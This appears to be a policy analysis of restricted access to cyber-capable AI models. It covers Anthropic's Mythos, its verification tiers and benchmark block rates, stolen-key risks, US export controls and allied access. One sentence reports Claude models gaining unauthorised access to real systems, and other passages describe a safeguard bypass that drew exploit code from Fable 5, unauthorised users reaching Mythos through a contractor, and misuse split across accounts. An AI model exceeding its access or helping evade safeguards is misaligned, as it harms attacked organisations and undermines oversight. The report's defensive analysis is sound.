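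VulnCheck, a company that collects information about software flaws, has questioned Anthropic's data in more detail. When it examined an early version of the public record, Anthropic had validated and reported only 467 of the 23,000 possible flaws, and had passed on another 1,129 unvalidated, at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for publishing severity ratings without showing how it or its reviewers had worked them out. When VulnCheck looked again after five months, it still found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, in bulk, which made some of the dates misleading. VulnCheck nevertheless considers AI tools such as Claude extremely valuable for finding flaws.

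Anthropic has a good reason for withholding some details. In April the maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and a full description of the others would have helped attackers. The company published cryptographic hashes instead, which are short codes calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had that exact document when it published the hash. Until then, the hash can't show that the document describes a serious flaw, or any flaw at all. Schneier's complaint was reasonable in May, but it becomes less so as Anthropic releases more documents for outsiders to check.

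Anthropic also had commercial reasons to present Mythos as exceptionally powerful. It filed confidentially to sell shares to the public the day before it announced the June expansion, after governments and banks had spent weeks asking for the model. These incentives are a good reason to prefer outside tests to the company's own descriptions, but they don't show that Anthropic invented the danger.

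A shortage of computing capacity could be another motive, since Anthropic may not have been able to serve millions of customers in April. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output once the credits ran out (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's estimate of its running costs also supports this explanation. Capacity may well have affected the timing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out cybersecurity. When it later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it blocked dual-use security work on that model.

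The most alarming accounts of Mythos overstated what it could do. It couldn't reliably break into well-defended networks by itself, its Firefox exploits worked only without the sandbox, and it failed to write a working exploit for one of the flaws Anthropic featured, which was in software that keeps cloud customers separate from each other. But many hospitals and small companies don't have well-defended networks, and attackers could have combined the model with their own skills. Given the exploit results and the lack of good safeguards, I think Anthropic was right not to release the full model to everyone in April. The case for limiting it to about 50 organisations is weaker. Including more verified defenders could have let them start searching for flaws sooner, though each new member would have made a leak more likely.

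### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported on 23 April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The company doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

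The harm seems to have been small, mainly because these people chose not to attack anyone. They got in on the day of the announcement and kept their access for about two weeks, so neither the selection of partners nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped them. Carefully vetting Apple or JPMorganChase does not prevent someone from reaching the model through a contractor that neither company has heard of.

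The risk grows with the number of organisations involved. Suppose each one has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Stricter security requirements, such as those Anthropic set for the organisations that joined in June, can reduce the chance for each member, but they would have to reduce it by about three quarters to offset the growth from 50 to 200.

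This kind of leak is still less serious than the theft of the model's parameters, because Anthropic can cut off an unauthorised user once it notices.

In August Anthropic began to share the benefits of Mythos without giving every user direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. Someone who stole a login to one of these products might learn about the customer's unfixed flaws, but couldn't direct the model to attack anyone else. Organisations that need to give Mythos their own instructions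 still have to apply for direct access. Since October that has meant joining the Cyber Verification Program, which now includes Glasswing.

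## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its three tiers

Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program in mid-April 2026, shortly after it announced Glasswing. The new programme was for security professionals whose work kept triggering the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers.

The original programme had a single level of access. A July version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two groups. Anthropic blocked prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, even for approved customers. It would unblock high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting flaws, for applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose. Applying was free, and Anthropic aimed to reply within two business days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher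 who was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon.

Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Having only one level of access also left it little room for compromise. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic unblocked basic penetration testing, simulated attacks and bug bounty work (finding flaws in return for rewards) all at once. An applicant who only wanted to take malware apart would have received the same permissions.

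### What each tier allows

The table gives the rules that Anthropic had in place on 2 December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, building detection tools, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
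| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a testing team, accreditation or track record | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | A second login check, API keys replaced every seven days (stricter from 15 December) | Phishing-resistant login, expiring keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
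| Users | No default limit for organisations, one for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same models, among them Opus 5.5 and the two newest versions of Mythos. A volunteer who maintains one piece of software can therefore apply to use Mythos, which was available to only about 50 organisations in April. The tiers differ in how much security work Anthropic's safeguards block. At OpenAI, by contrast, customers in the higher tier also get a retrained model.

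Few newcomers will get Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government, and running a power grid is not enough on its own to qualify a company. Glasswing's members moved into this tier automatically and keep the models they already use without a new review. A software maker that joined Glasswing in April may therefore face fewer blocks than a rival that does the same work and applies today.

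Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including destroying data or devices on a large scale, overwhelming a service with traffic, causing physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request in which the user states malicious intent. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards still block Red Team customers in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. None of the tiers loosens safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

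Many developers will never need to apply to the program, because much security work needs no approval. Anyone can ask Anthropic's generally available models to review code, look for flaws in source code they own, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users can now also use its most capable general model to find flaws, but not to develop exploits.

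Anthropic can refuse an organisation even if it meets the listed requirements. In October the company said it might turn down applicants whose main business was not cyber defence, and was more cautious about those mainly serving military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant who fails can try again after seven days, which is more lenient than OpenAI's identity check. An applicant who seeks a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

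### An open-source maintainer on a personal plan

Suppose a woman maintains a free program that opens image files, and she pays for Claude's Pro plan herself. She can already ask Claude to search her code for flaws. Claude finds one that crashes the program, and she wants to know whether an attacker could use the crash to take over a computer. She needs the answer to decide whether to spend her weekend on a fix, but Claude's safeguards may block it from testing this.

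She applies for Defense Access as an individual and needs a passport, a phone in case she is asked for a selfie, and a description of her project. She must also confirm that she uses a second login check and replaces any API keys every week. CNA reported in October that the tier was open to maintainers and to researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The December rules don't require her to prove such a record, but links to public evidence of her work would speed up the review. Screenshots and LinkedIn profiles usually aren't enough. The name on the evidence must match the name Anthropic is checking, which could be awkward if she publishes code under a pseudonym.

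If Anthropic approves her, access turns on automatically. She can check whether the flaw is real and dangerous, and she can look for flaws in other people's software as long as she works independently and follows the rules of each bug bounty or disclosure programme. She has to buy extra credits to use Mythos, because the Pro plan doesn't include it.

She can't get permission to develop a full exploit, however good her record, because Red Team Access is only for organisations. If a foundation owns her project, it could apply, but it would need a testing team with a named leader, proof of an established security programme and evidence of the team's skill. Few open-source foundations could supply all that. It may be better for her to report the crash to an approved team and let them write the exploit.

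Her individual approval also doesn't cover paid work for clients. If a phone maker hired her to check its version of the program, she would need a separate approval, which requires the name of a company officer who takes responsibility.

### A small testing firm without accreditation

The bank from the opening example might hire a penetration-testing firm with six employees. Anthropic wants outside testers to apply themselves, so the bank can't apply for the firm. The firm uses Claude's Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm first has to move to an Enterprise or API account.

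Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs from a testing firm: an accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security teams), authority to assign numbers to newly discovered flaws, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The proof must be in the firm's own name, so a credit that one of its testers earned as a hobbyist doesn't count.

A firm with none of these proofs must meet four conditions. As described earlier, it must have been registered for at least a year, which excludes newer firms even if they are competent, and it must have two certified testers. It also needs public information about its testing services and evidence of a real job, such as a client reference or redacted test report less than a year old.

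A young company could get around this by finding a new flaw in widely used software, reporting it responsibly and taking the CVE credit in its own name. This is a sensible alternative, although CVE credits will become weaker evidence of skill as AI models make flaws easier to find. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

A six-person firm may find it harder to meet the required security controls than to provide the evidence. Testers who work on their own laptops would need company-controlled machines, and the firm would have to run background checks. Only members of the team named in the application can use the access.

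After all this, the firm can still attack only its own systems. To test the bank, it needs approval for a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and the bank receives finished reports. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. The two reviews together should take at least three weeks if Anthropic meets its targets, but Red Team reviews are running late. The firm should apply well before it has a contract that depends on the model.

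### The CyScenarioBench results

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks built by the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, older tests set isolated tasks, while this one measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with several connected stages. Anthropic gave ten challenges, with five attempts at each, to Claude Opus 5.5, which in October it called its most capable cyber model yet. It set the safeguards as they would be for each kind of customer.

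| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 67.6% of attempts with no safeguards. With Red Team Access, it succeeded in 68%, so the remaining safeguards had almost no effect on its success at these tasks. The 16 failures under Red Team Access came from the model's limited skill. ETV Bharat treats the 67.6% as the result for Specialized Access, but that tier still has some blocks.

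The gate separates the tiers as Anthropic intended. Customers with no approval can't start one of these attacks, and those with Defense Access can rarely finish one. The test also confirms the importance of vetting Red Team applicants properly, because an attacker who is approved would have almost the model's full ability, at least until monitoring catches them.

The four successes under Defense Access matter because that tier has the lightest checks and accepts individuals. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, and repeated blocks would give Anthropic a reason to look at the account. Ten challenges are too few to determine the real chance. A real attacker would also disguise the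 requests, which a fixed set of attack tasks doesn't measure.

None of these figures measures how often Claude refuses real defensive work. Every task in the benchmark is an attack, so the 46 blocks under Defense Access were correct under Anthropic's rules. A filter that refused everything related to security would also have blocked all 50 attempts made without access, but it would have refused to help a hospital investigate a break-in.

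To measure false refusals, Anthropic could collect tasks that Defense Access is meant to cover, such as analysing a malware sample or confirming that a patch works, and publish the share that its safeguards block. The closest figure so far is Anthropic's claim that the safeguards released with Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before. This does not give the actual rate, which could have fallen from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, and it applies to the general model rather than the tiers. Anthropic still warns approved customers to expect some blocks on permitted work.

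### Stolen keys and shared access

An API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, makes an approved account easier to misuse because anyone who copies the key can send requests too. Developers sometimes leave keys in published code by accident. Anthropic has seen thieves misuse its business customers' credentials, and the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview in April gained access through a vendor.

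Replacing a key every seven days limits the damage from theft, but a key stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to attack a company. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic therefore bars Defense Access customers from using long-lived keys.

It recommends a replacement called Workload Identity Federation. The customer's program gets a signed statement of its identity from a service the customer already uses, such as Google Cloud or GitHub. Anthropic checks the signature against rules the customer has set, then returns a temporary pass. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the pass expires within minutes and that the customer has no permanent secret to store or leak. An attacker who takes over the computer running the program could still request new passes.

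The same deadline applies to phishing-resistant login. A criminal can get past an ordinary second check by building a fake login page and tricking an employee into typing in the code from their phone. A hardware key or passkey prevents this because it responds only to the genuine website. Red Team and Specialized customers already need this protection. Anthropic gives these customers conflicting instructions about their API keys. In one part of its programme page it requires them to replace keys every seven days, and in another it tells them to turn keys off.

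Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. For API customers, a workspace (a separate area within the account) stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Administrators count towards the user limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, every workspace loses its special access. But Anthropic relies on the customer's word for background checks and device controls. Limits on outbound connections could also help contain an agent that strays from its task, a concern after Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

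Resale creates a similar problem, because an honest customer could pass the model's abilities to people whom Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product and divides them by how much control the end customer gets:

- In a managed service, such as the testing firm's, customers never send prompts or see the raw output.
- In a constrained product, such as a code scanner, customers use a tool but can't direct the model. Anthropic wasn't accepting these products in October but had begun to by early December, for Defense Access only.
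- In an unconstrained product, customers can write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Without these rules, a criminal could buy access through a company that has passed every check, though the rules may frustrate a security company that wants to sell an AI assistant.

### Data retention and client confidentiality

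The bank's contracts may forbid suppliers from storing details of its unfixed flaws elsewhere. If the testing firm uses Claude for the work, Anthropic will normally store those details, because the programme requires data retention.

This dispute extends beyond the verification programme. On 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors didn't follow. IAPS researchers had predicted this commercial pressure a year earlier.

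The security argument for keeping records is strong. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each may look like an ordinary mistake on its own. An attacker can also divide a campaign into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

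Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default, but a small group of reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a problem. The company logs each access and usually deletes the data after 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company hasn't shown why it needs 30 days rather than 10 or 60.

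Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September and released as a public beta in late November. Customers still keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Software scans it for signs of misuse. Metz reports that the software alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds something, but Anthropic can't see the related conversations. The customer's own staff investigate. The system is free apart from cloud charges. More than 100 customers helped design it, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

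This should work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief has stolen an employee's login, the bank wants to know and has good reason to act. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because a front company that got past Anthropic's vetting would receive the warning about its own misuse, and Anthropic would have to decide, without reading the evidence, whether to cut off the company's access. The verification programme normally requires human review of automated flags, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards removes Anthropic's staff from that review.

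The arrangement also suits large companies better than small ones. A bank has a security team that can investigate alerts at any hour, but the six-person testing firm may not. The maintainer on a personal plan has no comparable choice, because Anthropic already keeps data from consumer accounts.

On 2 December Anthropic was still waiting for the system's general release before offering it to members of the verification programme. In the meantime, members exempt from data retention can use the exemption only for work on their own systems. The testing firm therefore needs the bank to accept that Anthropic will store the details of the test, or it must do the most sensitive parts without Claude.

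## When the US government decides who has access

In the cases so far, a company set the criteria for access and decided who met them. In June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. For two weeks no customer could use either model, and for a few days after that only organisations on a government list could use Mythos 5.

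### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer. US agencies had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. The government does not appear to have confirmed this.

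On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

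Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. A day later, The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

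Commerce does not appear to have published any of Lutnick's three letters. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic and from journalists who saw copies. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a public post by Lutnick about the outcome, in which he said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd, because an executive order from the same month disclaims any power to approve models before release.

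### What the government feared

Lutnick's first letter apparently gave a reason for the restrictions without the facts behind it, which may explain why press accounts of it differ. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. The regulation he relied on requires a finding of that kind. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic also said the letter lacked specific details.

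The facts seem to have come from Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, in which the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) also raised concerns, a detail missing from Anthropic's account.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards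 and found them extraordinarily strong.

The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Nobody has published enough of the correspondence to settle the dispute.

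The government had a better reason to worry than the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous work. But this doesn't explain why the order was based on nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian one, and the vetted partners who used Mythos 5 had little need for one. The focus on foreigners is better explained by the law that Lutnick chose.

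### A new use of export law

The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. A 2018 law lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

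An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before. The law firm Mayer Brown says Lutnick's letter was new in several other ways. It covered the model itself and counted remote use of the model as an export, whereas the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights, or parameters.

If a Canadian engineer sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill before Congress in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

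The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability gives the finding of risk some factual basis.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain himself. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether Commerce had followed the agency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it names a technology for control, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access.

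The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued over the order in Washington on 23 June. Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 law and other laws. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. With no restriction left to strike down, the court may never rule on whether he had the authority to impose them.

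### How the government's list worked

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners". He listed them in an annex and exempted them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All other organisations remained blocked, and the letter changed nothing for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

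| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 | Commerce's list, 26 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, together with the government for the top tier | The Commerce Secretary |
| Criteria | Anthropic publishes requirements for each tier | None published |
| How to join | Apply online | No public application process |
| Nationality | Anthropic excludes unsupported locations and Chinese companies | Listed organisations were all American, but their foreign staff could use the model |
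| After a refusal | Apply again after seven days | No appeal in the reported text |

The comparison is slightly too favourable to Anthropic, which also chose its first Glasswing partners in April without open applications. It is also unclear whether Anthropic proposed the names on the government's list. Mayer Brown quotes the company describing the listed organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which resembles Glasswing's aim. But a company that was left out of Glasswing could still turn to another developer, whereas the government can restrict several developers at once.

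Under the original order, the only formal way for a foreign user to get access was for Anthropic to apply to Commerce for a licence, and nobody had published the criteria for granting one. The later list was more practical than the original ban because it granted access by organisation. A Canadian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 without a licence, while a Canadian bank could not use it at all.

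Verifying each user's nationality would have been difficult even with the identity checks Anthropic had introduced in April. Those checks applied to only some users, and a driving licence doesn't usually show citizenship. A passport isn't enough either, because American export rules generally treat a foreigner with permanent residence like a citizen.

### Foreign customers and partners

The ban affected American companies as well as foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the controls could apply to requests sent automatically by their own software. A sales tool might switch to the newest Claude model without anyone choosing it and send it questions from a contractor in India. To comply while keeping access for its American staff, a company would have to know the nationality of everyone whose requests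 could reach the model.

Defenders lost access too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. Parts of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report cited by GovCon Wire. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

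The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, in the US and abroad. Four weeks earlier, it had announced Glasswing's international expansion, which reportedly included NATO and the EU agency ENISA. Anthropic does not appear to have said when each foreign partner regained access.

In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the successor, Mythos 5.1, was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The Fable line has stayed on general sale and has since reached version 5.2.

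### The government's continuing role

President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the models. The order is a weaker version of a draft he was due to sign on 21 May. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

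Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government before release, with a 30-day review window. Because the measurements are classified, outsiders will find it hard to check why a model is or isn't covered.

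Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under a different law, so developers have good reason to doubt how voluntary the scheme is. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before it released Fable 5, but it still received an order three days after the launch.

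OpenAI also limited access at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June before a wider release in July. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but news reports, including Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, said the administration had approved the partners. The government would have much more control if it could reject partners than if it only received a list of them.

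Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls on Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious use of Fable or Mythos, and to work with it on procedures for releasing future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, so the government can still use the threat of them.

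Anthropic also publicly promised that before it releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let government partners test the model and its safeguards. It promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and join a clearinghouse that the executive order set up for software flaws.

The government has the most direct say over individual customers in Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme, where it reviews every new applicant jointly with Anthropic. Applicants can read Anthropic's requirements, but these do not cover what the government looks for or what happens if the two disagree. The arrangement is far narrower than the June order because it applies only to organisations that need access with the fewest safeguards.

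### Access for allied governments

Other states' access depends on decisions by American companies and, since June, by American officials. OpenAI has given its cyber models to ENISA and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to help defend civilian infrastructure.

NATO's core institutions get access to OpenAI through the alliance's communications and information agency. These institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which is heavy use but little indication of how much safer NATO's networks have become. OpenAI also supported a 2026 military cyber exercise in which participants built AI agents and worked alongside them.

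Poland offers better evidence of a benefit. Its national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, MikroTik's software for network equipment. The researchers directed the work and checked the results on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these blocked attacks it had already observed. Most results from the access programmes are counts of flaws, which don't show that anyone stopped an attack.

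ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and fixes are available for all four. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, reported on a review of 27 software projects. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws the review found and confirmed 95% of those. The review used models from more than one developer, so the results can't all be credited to OpenAI's models.

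Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a list of governments whose requests it has refused. The clearest known delay affected Anthropic's international partners in June and July. A country outside NATO and the EU may find it harder to get its request considered, and it has no vote in the American elections that determine who runs the Commerce Department.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

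Earlier proposals would have placed checks on the companies that rent out computers. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers.

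The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024, based partly on an order President Trump had signed in January 2021. The rule would have required cloud companies to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. Companies would also have had to collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. Commerce could also have restricted accounts linked to particular foreign people or countries.

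The rule was aimed at foreigners, but a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, so Americans would also have faced at least a basic check.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order stayed in force, but Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. American cloud companies therefore seem to have no general duty to identify customers in this way. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June 2026, concerns exports and would not by itself restore the 2024 scheme.

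Such checks would reach some people whom Anthropic and OpenAI cannot, because someone who downloads an open-weight model still needs powerful computers to run it and may rent them. A verified account would give investigators a name, but the cloud company would not normally see what the customer asked the model. The training reports would not have covered this customer, because Biden's interim threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, far more than anyone needs to run a finished model. A determined attacker could also buy computers or rent them outside the United States.

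### Arguments over public authority

Anthropic makes part of the case for government control. In its statement on the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A law could keep rivals from winning customers by doing fewer checks.

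Public agencies may also know things that a company does not, such as whether an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. And they don't sell the model, whereas Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping Fable 5 on sale, however sound its technical arguments were.

OpenAI accepted the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Chatham House criticises the government's approach as volatile. The security executives objected that each day without the models was a day defenders could not use them to find flaws. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, leading developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

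Letting a minister restrict one company by private letter also creates a political risk, because outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from a punishment. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then put the company on a national security blacklist, and Anthropic is suing the Pentagon over it. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order, and the pressure on OpenAI suggests that officials had wider worries.

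Published criteria would reduce this problem. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could put a technical threshold in a temporary category of its export control list, so that all developers would know which models need a licence. Commerce would then have to justify the threshold it chose. Anthropic says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. If so, a threshold based on that report would also have covered GPT-5.5, but it would not have stopped Kimi K2.7.

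## Restricted access to biological capabilities

Anthropic's approval for security work doesn't include access to restricted biological capabilities, and OpenAI runs separate schemes for life scientists. As with exploits, a beneficial project and a dangerous one can need the same answer from a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against.

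### OpenAI's first programme for life scientists

In its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI described a Life Science Research Special Access Program that it was still building. The company divided sensitive biology into three groups and decided who could get help with each:

- Weaponisation is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as disguising an order for dangerous DNA. OpenAI blocks it for everyone.
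- High-risk dual-use biology is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or spreading an agent that can reproduce itself, even for a vaccine. Only vetted customers get detailed answers.
- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations, which anyone can get.

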